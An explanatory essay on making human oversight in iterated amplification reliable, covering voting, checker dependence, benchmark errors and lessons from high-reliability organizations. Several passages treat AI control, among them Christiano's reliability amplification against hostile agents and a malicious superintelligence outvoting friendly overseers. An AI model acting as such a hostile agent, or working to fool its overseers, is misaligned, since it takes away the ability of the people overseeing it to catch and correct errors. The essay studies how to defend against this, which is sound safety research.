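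Final answers are much more reliable if the tree can absorb some mistakes. In the earlier calculation where only 20% of bad subanswers did damage, single overseers gave a bad final answer 14% of the time. Three voters per node would reduce this to 0.4% if all errors were independent, and to 1.8% if a tenth were common-cause. So voting can be well worthwhile even when overseers share some errors, provided that they also catch most of the bad subanswers that reach them.

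### Misleading questions

Common-cause errors limit how far extra voters can reduce the error rate, but in that example extra voters did no harm. They can raise the error rate if some questions mislead most people. Suppose each overseer is wrong 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 1% of questions are misleading and each overseer gets those wrong 60% of the time. A single overseer is wrong about 1% of the time overall. A majority vote of three is wrong 0.65% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 is wrong 0.98% of the time, because a large group nearly always gets misleading questions wrong.

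This is a general problem with Condorcet's theorem. In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Franz Dietrich (2008) argues that competence and independence can't both be justified for the same kind of probability. Across all questions, overseers are usually right, but their errors are not independent because they cluster on the misleading questions. Independence can be restored by considering only questions with the same wording, evidence and other shared influences, but some of those groups will consist of misleading questions, on which the overseers are not competent.

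Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) start from more defensible premises and prove a more modest theorem, that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a premise of this kind, which allows voters to be bad at some questions as long as they are good at others at least as often. For example, there must be at least as many questions that voters get right 60% of the time as ones they get right 40% of the time. The premise is false for the group of 101 overseers, which faces questions of the second kind and none of the first. Nobody knows whether it holds for real overseers, so a team would have to test different group sizes instead of assuming that larger is better.

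A split vote can be a sign that a question is misleading. The 101 overseers would be almost unanimous on an ordinary question but would split about 60 to 40 on a misleading one. The sign is still useful with only three overseers. They would split on about 1.2% of ordinary questions and 72% of misleading ones, so more than a third of all split votes would involve a misleading question. The team could send these questions to someone with more time or different training. It would get no warning if a faulty rule, or an attack that works on every copy, fooled all the overseers.

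### A checker who depends on the first worker

Instead of voting, a second overseer could read the first one's answer and look for mistakes. A mistake then gets through only if the first overseer makes it and the second misses it. THERP, the method for estimating human error in nuclear plants, has formulas that account for how much the second failure depends on the first. They take N, the chance that the second overseer would miss a mistake if the two failures were independent, and replace it with a weighted average of N and 1, where 1 means the second overseer is certain to miss it.

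In the table, the first overseer's error rate and N are both assumed to be 1%. The last column shows how often the tree of 1,111 nodes fails if any uncaught error is fatal.

| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses the mistake | With N = 1% | Both fail | Tree fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% | 11% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 0.06% | 48% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 0.15% | 81% |
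| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 0.5% | 99.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% | over 99.99% |

Even low dependence makes the checker six times as likely to miss a mistake. The effect is much smaller for a poor checker. One who would miss 30% of mistakes without dependence, as the radiologists did with rare cancers, would miss 33.5% under low dependence. Dependence is therefore mostly a concern for developers whose checkers are already good at finding mistakes.

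Swain and Guttmann considered zero dependence between a worker and a checker "most unusual", and expected dependence to increase with similarity in training, status and responsibility. Their example of a tax return suggests how to reduce it. Someone who adds a column of figures twice in the same way is likely to repeat a mistake. Adding from the bottom up the second time helps, but a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. If the person waits a day, the second addition is practically independent of the first, but they will probably misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. This suggests that an overseer who checks an answer should work through the question by a different route, but that neither a different route nor a fresh start will do much to prevent misreading of ambiguous wording.

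The numbers in the formulas are poorly supported. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for the weights of 5%, 14% and 50%. It recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated the weights from the mistakes of students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, all above the 14% weight for moderate dependence.

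These estimates are preliminary and probably too high. Each rests on 12 to 16 trials, and all eight pairs had at least one trial in which both actions failed, which pushes the estimates up. The actions were also successive steps by one person, and errors by two different people should usually be less dependent. Still, the study is a reason not to assume low dependence without evidence. Under the NRC's later guidance, analysts identify what connects two errors before they put a number on the dependence. An overseer team could do the same by listing what its checkers and first overseers have in common.

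### Reliability amplification

So far, an error has meant a wrong answer to a question with two possible answers. Christiano is more concerned about an agent that turns hostile while choosing among many possible actions. In 2016 he proposed reliability amplification, which combines several agents who usually behave well into a group that fails less often than any one of them. He thinks a step like this is necessary if developers train models by imitation.

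In Christiano's model, a small fraction ε of agents are hostile and the rest cooperate, whatever question they are asked. He treats questions that would turn almost any agent hostile as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

For a single decision, the procedure draws three agents and lets them talk for a while. Each agent then proposes an action, and all three vote on the proposals by approval voting, approving as many as they like. The proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random.

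Suppose 1% of agents are hostile. In a group of three, two or more are hostile only about 0.03% of the time, and the group then has little defence. Exactly one is hostile about 2.9% of the time, so the benefit of adding agents depends on how the group handles this case. If the two cooperative agents can't tell which proposal is bad and the group chooses at random, the hostile proposal wins a third of the time. The group then fails about 1% of the time overall, no less often than a single agent. If the cooperative agents block the hostile proposal nine times in ten, the group's failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

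The procedure can also be repeated with groups in place of individual agents. Three groups of three would fail about 0.1% of the time if groups were as good at rejecting each other's bad proposals as individuals are. Cooperative agents therefore don't have to be very good at recognizing a bad proposal. If they are clearly better than guessing, repetition can greatly reduce the failure rate, though each repetition triples the number of agents.

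### Why a simple vote is not enough

Working calculators all show the same sum, so a machine can compare the answers of three and discard one that differs from the other two. Cooperative overseers, however, may give different but acceptable answers to a question such as "How should the city improve its night buses?" Christiano gives the example of agents who choose at random among 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. His agents talk before they vote because, unless those with good answers can agree on one, voting can't distinguish the bad answer from the rest or reduce the failure rate below 1%.

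Most useful work also takes more than one decision. Suppose each overseer has a ten-step plan for the night buses, and the group adopts the first step of Amina's. Only Amina knows how the remaining steps fit together. If she turns hostile at step four, the others can't take over, and they may not recognize that her next step is wrong. So the overseers have to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. Christiano thinks it would also be enough if each pair could agree on a plan, as long as the third could judge between them after a failure. The obvious way for people to share a plan is to write it down, but they would have to include the reasons for each step, and some of those may be hard to put into words.

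The procedure also assumes that the agents are about equally able. With three agents, the chance that at least one is hostile is nearly 3ε, compared with ε for a single agent. Even if the other two always reject the hostile agent's proposal, its vote can decide between theirs. If they are as able as the hostile agent, they can make up for this by favouring the better proposal. But a much cleverer hostile agent could support whichever proposal has a flaw that neither of them can see, and so increase the number of subtle failures. In Christiano's most extreme case, two friendly humans deliberate with a malicious superintelligence, and he expects it to have far more influence than they do.

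Finally, deliberation takes time. An overseer who has 15 minutes for a question and spends 10 reading and criticizing other proposals has only 5 left to think about the question. Christiano says it is unclear whether anything can make up for this. A team could give its overseers more time, but it should then be compared with a single overseer who gets the same extra time.

### When do the gains outrun the losses?

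Reliability amplification makes a system more reliable but less capable, because its members spend time checking each other. Ordinary amplification has the opposite effect. Christiano hopes that alternating the two can improve both reliability and capability.

Suppose one round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and costs Δ units of capability. One round of ordinary amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and adds Δ′ units of capability. Alternating them produces a net gain if

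Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability regained. The condition uses logarithms because changes in reliability multiply while changes in capability add. For example, suppose ordinary amplification adds 3 units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, and each round of reliability amplification makes failures a third as common. Undoing the tenfold increase takes about 2.1 rounds. If each round reduces capability by 1 unit, the system ends up 0.9 units more capable and as reliable as before. If each round reduces it by 2 units, the system loses capability overall.

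The outlook is better if reliability amplification cuts the failure rate from ε to something like 3ε², as a majority vote does with independent errors. Suppose the system needs two rounds of ordinary amplification to regain the capability it loses in the vote, and those rounds together make failures 100 times as common. After one cycle that begins with the vote, a failure rate of ε becomes about 300ε². A rate of 0.1% falls to 0.03% after one cycle and about 0.003% after two, but a rate of 1% rises to 3% and then 27%. In this example, the failure rate falls only if the first overseers fail less often than about once in 300 times, so a modest improvement in selection or training could be enough to make it fall.

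Christiano describes 3ε² as roughly the best case. He expects the failure rate to fall by a fixed factor instead, because cooperative agents will sometimes fail to agree or to spot a bad proposal. He also notes that the reliability of the original human and of the training process limits how far it can fall. He considered his condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing", and thought that cascading failures could be fatal to the approach if reliability amplification worked badly. The condition is useful mainly for identifying what to measure, but its values for human overseers are not yet known.

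### Votes, discussion and weights

Independent votes are easy to collect, and they show where the overseers disagree. Discussion lets one overseer point out something the others missed, but it also lets a confident overseer talk the others into a mistake. Which effect is larger depends partly on how often the overseers are wrong before the discussion.

If three independent overseers are each wrong 1% of the time, about 3% of their yes-or-no votes will be split. The majority is right in 99 of every 100 split votes, so discussion can correct at most one of those 100 decisions, and it does net harm if it overturns more than one correct majority. If each overseer is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong in 20 of every 100 split votes, so discussion can correct far more errors. A team should therefore save discussion for hard questions.

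Discussion may also be one of the few ways to reduce the errors that overseers share. In the forecasting tournaments, putting people in teams was the only measure that clearly reduced bias. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that helping a crowd's members understand the question is important under their theorem, because even a very large crowd can be wrong. Under Condorcet's theorem, a large enough crowd is always right, so education and debate seem to matter little.

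The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a compromise between voting and discussion. Participants answer separately and give their reasons. An organizer then sends everyone an anonymous summary, and they may revise their answers, often for several rounds. A junior overseer can raise an objection this way without confronting a senior one, and participants don't know which answer came from the most respected colleague. But they may move towards the group's answer just because it is the group's. Agreement in the last round is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first, and a team should save the first answers.

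All these methods give every overseer equal weight, which can be a mistake if some are much better than others. Suppose errors are independent, and one overseer is wrong 1% of the time while two colleagues are each wrong 20% of the time. Their majority is wrong 4.3% of the time, so the team would do better to ignore the colleagues. Two colleagues with the same error rate should outvote the first overseer only if that rate is below about 9%.

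To set such weights, a team needs to know how accurate each overseer is, but it may have few questions with known answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating accuracy from the answers alone. It takes the majority answer to each question as a first guess and estimates how often each person departs from these guesses. It then recalculates the most probable answers, giving more weight to the people who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle. It can also estimate different kinds of error separately. For example, it might show that one overseer often passes dangerous plans but rarely rejects safe ones, so their objections deserve more weight than their approvals.

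In its basic form, the method assumes that people err independently once the right answer is fixed, so it treats a shared error as the right answer. If two overseers follow a manual with a bad rule and a third has never read it, the method will count the third overseer's correct answers to the affected questions as mistakes and give that overseer less weight on every other question too. A team can limit this by including questions whose answers it has established without using either the method or the bad rule.

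## What happened when several people checked the same work?

Researchers can measure how much a second checker adds if they later find out what the first one missed. They have done this for scientific literature searches, cancer screening and hospital drugs, with very different results.

### Separate readers who find more

Researchers doing a systematic review try to find every study on a question, such as whether a drug works. They begin by reading thousands of titles and abstracts and discarding the irrelevant ones. If they discard a relevant study by mistake, nobody is likely to look at it again, so most organizations that set standards for these reviews recommend that two people screen each record separately.

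Gartlehner and colleagues (2020) compared screening by one reviewer with screening by two in a randomized trial with a crowd of reviewers. According to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, a single reviewer missed 13.4% of the relevant studies on average, and two reviewers missed 2.5%. If the reviewers' misses were independent, and a pair lost a study only when both missed it, the pair would have missed about 1.8%, which is within the trial's margin of error. The second reviewer therefore reduced misses nearly as much as independent errors would predict. But adding the second reviewer makes the job about two and a half times as long, presumably because the two must also settle their disagreements.

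Reviewers varied widely around the average. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* examined 23 screenings that experienced reviewers had done alone. The median reviewer missed 5% of the relevant studies, but the worst missed 58%, according to *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews*. One evaluation found that using a single screener substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases, while another found no change.

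A second reviewer may not be necessary for every record. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* describes rules for accepting one reviewer's rejection if the abstract fails on several grounds or on an objective one. These rules kept between 98% and 100% of the relevant studies. An overseer team could let one overseer decide which transit design costs more to build, and add a second only to judge whether a design is fair.

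Radiologists in many breast screening programmes also work in pairs. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, each of which a second radiologist read without knowing the first one's conclusion. The first radiologists recalled 2,928 women for further tests, and 616 of them had cancer. The second radiologists recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer, so the first had missed about 12% of the cancers that the pairs found. The other 530 women did not have cancer, or between six and seven for each additional cancer found. The second radiologists read about 1,200 mammograms for each additional cancer.

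In these programmes, either radiologist could recall a woman without the other's agreement, which is sensible when a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm. Overseers could use the same rule for dangerous plans, but each extra overseer would add false alarms.

Some programmes limit false alarms by having the two radiologists discuss their disagreements or ask a third person to decide. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, a study of 28,636 women, 5.6% of the mammograms needed this. Double reading led to only 44 more recalls and found 11 more cancers. It missed 5.2% of cancers, compared with 12.2% for single reading. If the two radiologists' errors had been independent, double reading would have missed only about 1.5%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some cancers are hard for any radiologist to see, or that a radiologist who had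 seen one was sometimes overruled in discussion.

### Double-checking medication

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 94 of 97 respondents said their hospital required this for injected chemotherapy, and 82 said it did for other drugs given into a vein.

There is little evidence that having several people check the same work reduces errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications when checking alone and 2.12 when checking in pairs. At those rates, hospitals would need about 1,160 double-checks to prevent one error, and the researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered much to patients.

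A systematic review summarized in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. Most of the studies it compared either did not define independent double-checking or did not record whether nurses did it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a review by Koyama and colleagues for the stronger claim that double-checking as nurses practise it is not effective. The more cautious conclusion is easier to defend, because a study can't show that independent checks fail if the nurses rarely made any.

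The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose alone, then compares it with the first nurse's. In a primed check, the second nurse already knows the first one's answer, and it is easy to agree when a colleague holds up a syringe and says "That's five milligrams, isn't it?" The form doesn't show which kind of check was done, because both nurses sign it either way.

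Direct observation shows that a check can involve very little. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and missed the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, the median participant did one of the seven items on the double-check list. The most common item was the dose, which 48% checked.

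Procedures may work especially badly in emergencies and simulations, but nurses face some of the same obstacles on an ordinary ward. Interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded rooms make it hard to concentrate, and sometimes no second nurse is free. Some nurses also consider the check unnecessary. This is understandable if errors are as rare as two or three in 1,000, since a nurse could do hundreds of checks without finding one.

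An overseer team could avoid the primed check fairly easily by having its software hide the first overseer's answer until the second had submitted one, as the radiologists' programme did with the first reading. The team would then need two complete answers at each of the tree's 1,111 nodes. If each answer takes 15 minutes, the first set takes about 278 hours of work, and the second doubles that. Having the second overseer spend five minutes looking at the first answer instead would add only about 93 hours, so the team would be tempted to do that.

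### Expert-checked questions with wrong answers

AI developers have made a similar choice when checking benchmarks, the sets of questions they use to measure what AI models can do. A benchmark needs a correct answer to each question, or at least a reliable way to recognize one. Experts checked three well-known benchmarks before release, but people later found errors in a large share of the questions.

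Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the 2,500 difficult academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), and reviewers with graduate degrees then examined the questions in two rounds. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews. In the second, the organizers and the best reviewers chose which questions to include, with access to the earlier comments. But reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes, and a whole review was estimated to take three to five minutes. Several people could therefore approve a question without any of them having solved it.

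FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems to search scientific literature, noticed the problem when it tried its own system on the questions. It reported in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research.

Phan and colleagues then ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions, with several reviewers for each question and a chance for its author to reply. They estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as doubtful. Their estimate for the whole public set was 15.4%.

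They argue that the lower figure is fairer, because one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and the others did not. This is a good reason to use several reviewers. But the person who wrote a question has a stake in it and usually knows more about the subject than the reviewers do, so their reply might also persuade reviewers to drop a correct objection. The true error rate could be above or below 18%.

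The organizers' selection method probably made matters worse. They accepted a question for review only if leading AI models failed to give the official answer. When the official answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly was counted as failing. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts to write a question that met this condition, and about 13,000 succeeded. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, and that the models failed all of them. These 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers. An overseer team would create the same problem if it built its hard test questions from cases where the AI assistants disagreed with the official answer.

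In a later audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved only 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation, and many of the unsettled questions may be sound, so these figures don't show that three-quarters of the questions had wrong answers. But on the text-only questions whose wording or answer they corrected, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. Some of this gain may be artificial, because the auditors used AI models' answers as evidence for the corrections, although human experts had the final say.

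SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an AI model can fix real faults in software, had a more careful review. The model is given a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the change works. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version, and kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what the earlier reviewers missed. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and another team confirmed any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had serious flaws. The audit covered only these hard problems, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole set of 500, but at least 16% of those 500 are seriously flawed.

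In about a third of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow. For one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a good repair that used a different name would fail. Nearly a fifth of the problems had tests that were too broad. One set covered three faults when the description mentioned only one.

Three competent engineers could overlook a narrow test because anyone who has just read the original repair already knows what the function is called, so the test looks reasonable. The flaw is much easier to notice after solving the problem differently and failing the test. More reviewers who start from the same repair might all make the same mistake.

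Checking FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is difficult for another reason. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and checking an answer by solving the problem would take about as long. The research organization Epoch AI describes the problems as "crafted and vetted by expert mathematicians", but its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed another 12.

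### How the errors came to light

AI systems helped expose the errors in all three benchmarks. FutureHouse combined its experts' judgement with "AI-backed analysis", according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. OpenAI began its audit because progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and its engineers used its model's repeated failures to decide where to look. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of these warnings were correct but had people check them before publishing the corrections.

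AI models are useful here because they approach a question differently from the people who wrote it and can work through hundreds of long problems without hurrying. An overseer team could likewise have a model answer each question separately, then examine the cases where its answer differed from theirs.

The assistants in iterated amplification are a poor choice for this job, though. They have learned from the overseers' answers, so they may repeat the overseers' mistakes. A model with different training would be less likely to repeat them, but it might still share some if it had learned from similar people. The team would also have to keep the model's answers from the overseers until they had finished.

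The benchmarks also had many users with a reason to look for mistakes, such as companies that wanted to know why their models scored badly. Even so, about 18 months passed between the release of SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's audit. In iterated amplification, people outside the team may never read an overseer's answer to a subquestion deep in the tree. If a similar error went unnoticed there for that long, developers might train several generations of assistants on it.

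### Why a second check can fail

The political scientist Scott Sagan offered an explanation that fits many of these cases. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons he called common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

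Common-mode errors are the same common-cause errors that arise in voting, and the five-minute rule for *Humanity's Last Exam* probably produced some. A fourth reviewer under the same rule would probably have helped little, because that reviewer could have skipped the same difficult step. An extra safeguard can also introduce a new danger. A second overseer with the power to change answers can spoil a correct one, just as an extra guard might help a thief.

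Social shirking happens when people do less because they share a responsibility with others. When two nurses check the same work, the second may assume that the first was careful, while the first expects the second to catch any slip. Suppose a checker working alone catches 90% of mistakes, but each of two checkers catches only 68% because they rely on each other. Even if their misses are independent, a mistake gets past both 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%, of the time. The pair is no better than the single checker and uses twice as many people.

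To detect this, the team could plant mistakes and compare how many each checker finds alone and in a pair, since counting the sign-offs on each answer would not reveal it. The team could also make one person responsible for each part of the check. For example, one overseer might trace every figure back to its source, while another looks for anything the user could not see or stop. Each would then know that nobody else was going to do their part. But the check would lose some redundancy, since only one person would look for each kind of mistake.

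Overcompensation occurs when people take more risks because they feel protected. An overseer who knows that a colleague will check the answer may spend 10 minutes on a question that needs 15. Suppose this raises the overseer's error rate from 1% to 5%, and the checker misses a tenth of the errors. The final error rate is then 0.5%, instead of the 0.1% it would be if the overseer had stayed careful. Checking still helps in this example, but four-fifths of the remaining errors occur because the overseer was less careful. If the checker missed a third of the errors, the final rate would be about 1.7%, which is worse than the 1% rate of a careful overseer with no checker.

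It is uncertain how often redundancy backfires like this. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as its managers added guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an argument is coherent, but its results depend on what the modeller assumes about the guards. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, worries that adding guards could make them feel less like valued members of a team, and finds some evidence of harmful side effects in interviews with guards at American plants. He also notes Sagan's concession that more guards might still help, and that these arguments show only that the number needs careful thought.

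The mammogram programmes support this more moderate view. Their radiologists may also have relied on each other, but the second reader still found cancers that the first had missed. Each radiologist had to decide separately about every image, and both decisions were recorded.

Overcompensation is harder to detect, because the team would have to know how carefully the first overseer would have worked without a checker. It could find out by randomly choosing which questions will get a second check and telling overseers before they begin. If some of the questions have known answers, the team can compare the first overseers' own error rates with and without a checker. A higher rate with a checker would suggest overcompensation, and the team could then try announcing the second check only after the first overseer had submitted an answer.

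## What can be borrowed from high-reliability organizations?

Shirking and overcompensation can make a second check worthless, but they aren't inevitable. Sailors on the flight decks of American aircraft carriers check each other's work all day, and serious accidents are far rarer than you'd expect in such dangerous work. Researchers call carriers high-reliability organizations and have tried to work out what they do differently. If their habits can be copied, a team of overseers might benefit more from second checks than many hospitals do.

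### The Berkeley studies

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that could easily have had a disaster but had not. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they chose the US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. They relied mainly on long observation because they knew too little about the work to write a useful questionnaire.

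Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe how an aircraft carrier catches landing aircraft with cables. The crew must set the four engines that brake the cables to suit each aircraft's weight. A setting that is too heavy can pull out the aircraft's tailhook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the deck. Separate teams in different compartments set the engines by hand, while up to a dozen people listen in and compare the settings with what they expect. By April 1987, the USS *Enterprise* had made about a million settings with no recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in 20 years, and the researchers estimated the rate at about one in a million.

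If overseers did as well, the tree of 1,111 nodes would fail only about once in 900 times, even if a single error was enough to make it fail. But this rate includes only the wrong settings that nobody corrected. Crews don't record the ones they correct, so nobody knows how often the first person gets the setting wrong. The right setting also depends on facts about the aircraft, so any listener who knows those facts can recognize a mistake.

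Almost the whole crew of a carrier changes about every 40 months. Rochlin and colleagues think this helps, because nearly everyone is always teaching or learning, and newcomers question routines that others have stopped noticing. They call the Navy's written guidelines "the book of historical errors". The guidelines prohibit actions that have gone badly before, but contain little about how to do the job well. Saunders's less ambitious manual is similar, in that it would list only the steps overseers should avoid. Sailors learn the rest on board, and when the Navy cut one ship's training period by two weeks, the risks to its crew and equipment visibly rose.

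### Five principles and an escaped fire

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organizations, condensed this research into five principles. Their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) illustrates them with a fire that the US National Park Service lit in New Mexico in May 2000. The crew meant to burn 300 acres of dry vegetation at Cerro Grande so that it could not feed a larger fire later. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes, and caused about $1 billion in damage.

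The first principle is preoccupation with failure, which means treating a small lapse as a sign that something larger may be wrong. Early on, the crew could not put out one edge of the first strip they burned. This suggested that the fire was more active than planned, but they let it burn. An overseer who catches a bad subanswer should likewise report it as well as correct it. Suppose a team catches 40 bad subanswers a month and later learns of two that got through. If errors become 50% more common, the team will catch 60 and learn of three that got through. It would probably notice the 20 extra catches, but one extra miss would look like chance. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, acknowledges that the habit is hard to keep up.

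The principle of reluctance to simplify implies that people shouldn't trust a label or a score too quickly. Mike Powell, who was in charge of the burn, rated its difficulty on a scale of 1, 2 and 3. He should have used a scale of 1, 3 and 5, but someone had posted the wrong one online and nobody at the five federal firefighting agencies had noticed. Powell applied it correctly and concluded that the burn was of low to moderate complexity. On the right scale, it would have been moderate to high, which called for more firefighters. Overseers could guard against such mistakes by passing on the reasons for a subanswer along with any score. A team could also recruit people from different backgrounds, in the hope that one of them asks where a scale came from.

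Weick and Sutcliffe's third principle is sensitivity to operations, which means knowing what is happening now, not just what the plan says. On the morning after the burn began, Powell's side asked for a fresh crew to keep the fire from escaping, but the dispatcher refused to send one until the fire had officially escaped. In a tree of overseers, a few people could follow whole questions from top to bottom, and they might notice that one worker's guess about Amina's wishes had become another worker's instructions. But they would see far more than Christiano wants any overseer to see, which would expose them to more attacks.

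Commitment to resilience means expecting errors and preparing to recover from them. By the time help reached the Cerro Grande fire, some firefighters had worked for almost 30 hours. Aircraft carriers keep units below full capacity so that one can take over another's work. An overseer team could schedule its people for four-fifths of their hours, which would let them spend an hour instead of 15 minutes on a difficult question. It could also save every generation of assistants and practise going back to an earlier one.

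Under the last principle, deference to expertise, a decision goes to whoever knows most about it, whatever their rank. At 3 a.m., a temporary dispatcher told Powell to wait for a supervisor who started work at 7, although Powell was the one looking at the fire. In an oversight team, a junior overseer who used to drive buses might decide whether a night timetable is workable. The risk is that the others stop thinking for themselves. Weick and Sutcliffe suspect that some people at Cerro Grande watched the fire less carefully because Paul Gleason, a famous firefighter, was there. On questions that nobody can check, a team may also have little besides reputation to go on when deciding who the expert is.

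The fire illustrates the principles, but it is weak evidence that following them prevents disasters. After almost any disaster, an investigator can find a small failure that people ignored or an expert they didn't consult. The official inquiry into the fire found that the staff's judgements were not unreasonable, given what they knew before the burn.

### Letting anyone stop the work

Any sailor on a flight deck who sees a danger, even the lowest-ranking, must stop operations without asking a superior. Rochlin and colleagues report that officers may criticize the sailor's judgement afterwards, but do not punish a mistaken stop and often praise a correct one in public.

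Letting low-ranking sailors make decisions about landings works partly because stopping is safe. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that these sailors can abort a landing but cannot order one. An aircraft that doesn't land can usually circle over an empty sea, whereas a pilot who aborts a landing at a busy airport may fly towards another aircraft that is taking off.

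Overseers producing training data are closer to the carrier's position, because leaving a question unanswered usually does little harm. However, a stop has to reach the top of the tree to work. Suppose an overseer refuses to say which account settings limit card payments to $50 a week, suspecting that someone wants to control a spouse's money. If the overseer above asks somebody else, the refusal achieves nothing. But if every overseer can stop the whole tree, false alarms add up. Overseers who stopped needlessly on 0.1% of questions would halt 67% of trees with 1,111 nodes. A stop should therefore lead to a quick review, and the rest of the work should be kept until someone decides whether to continue.

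People also have to use the right to stop. In 2001, the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing training ship and sank it, killing nine people. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes a reliable crew that became unreliable within hours. It notes that the sonar operator and the flight control technician did not question their commander's actions, although their job descriptions required them to.

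### Does training teams to speak up save lives?

Around 1980, airlines began training crews to speak up, after accidents in which a junior officer noticed a problem but did not press the captain about it. Hospitals later adapted this training for operating teams.

The best-known test of this training took place in the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American military veterans. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals, of which 74 had completed the training and 34 had not. Staff learned to challenge each other over risks, hold a briefing before each operation and review the operation afterwards. Deaths fell by 18% in the hospitals with training and by 7% in the others.

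The hospitals were not assigned to the two groups at random, and those with training began with a higher death rate. Adjusted for differences between patients, their rate fell from 17 to 14 deaths per 1,000 operations, while the rate at the other hospitals fell from 15 to 14. Some of the larger fall could therefore be a return to the average. But hospitals improved more the longer they had been in the programme, by about one fewer death per 2,000 operations for each additional three months, as one would expect if the training worked.

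The programme also included checklists and a year of coaching, so it is hard to say which part helped. The briefing would be the easiest part for overseers to copy. Before a difficult question, they could spend two minutes agreeing on how the answer might go wrong and who will watch for each problem. Since overseers might not be able to tell whether this had helped, the team would have to test it on questions with known answers.

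### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good habits could make every system safe. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are to be expected in systems that have both interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, where trouble spreads faster than people can understand and stop it. He wrote of Three Mile Island, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). Extra safeguards can make matters worse, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

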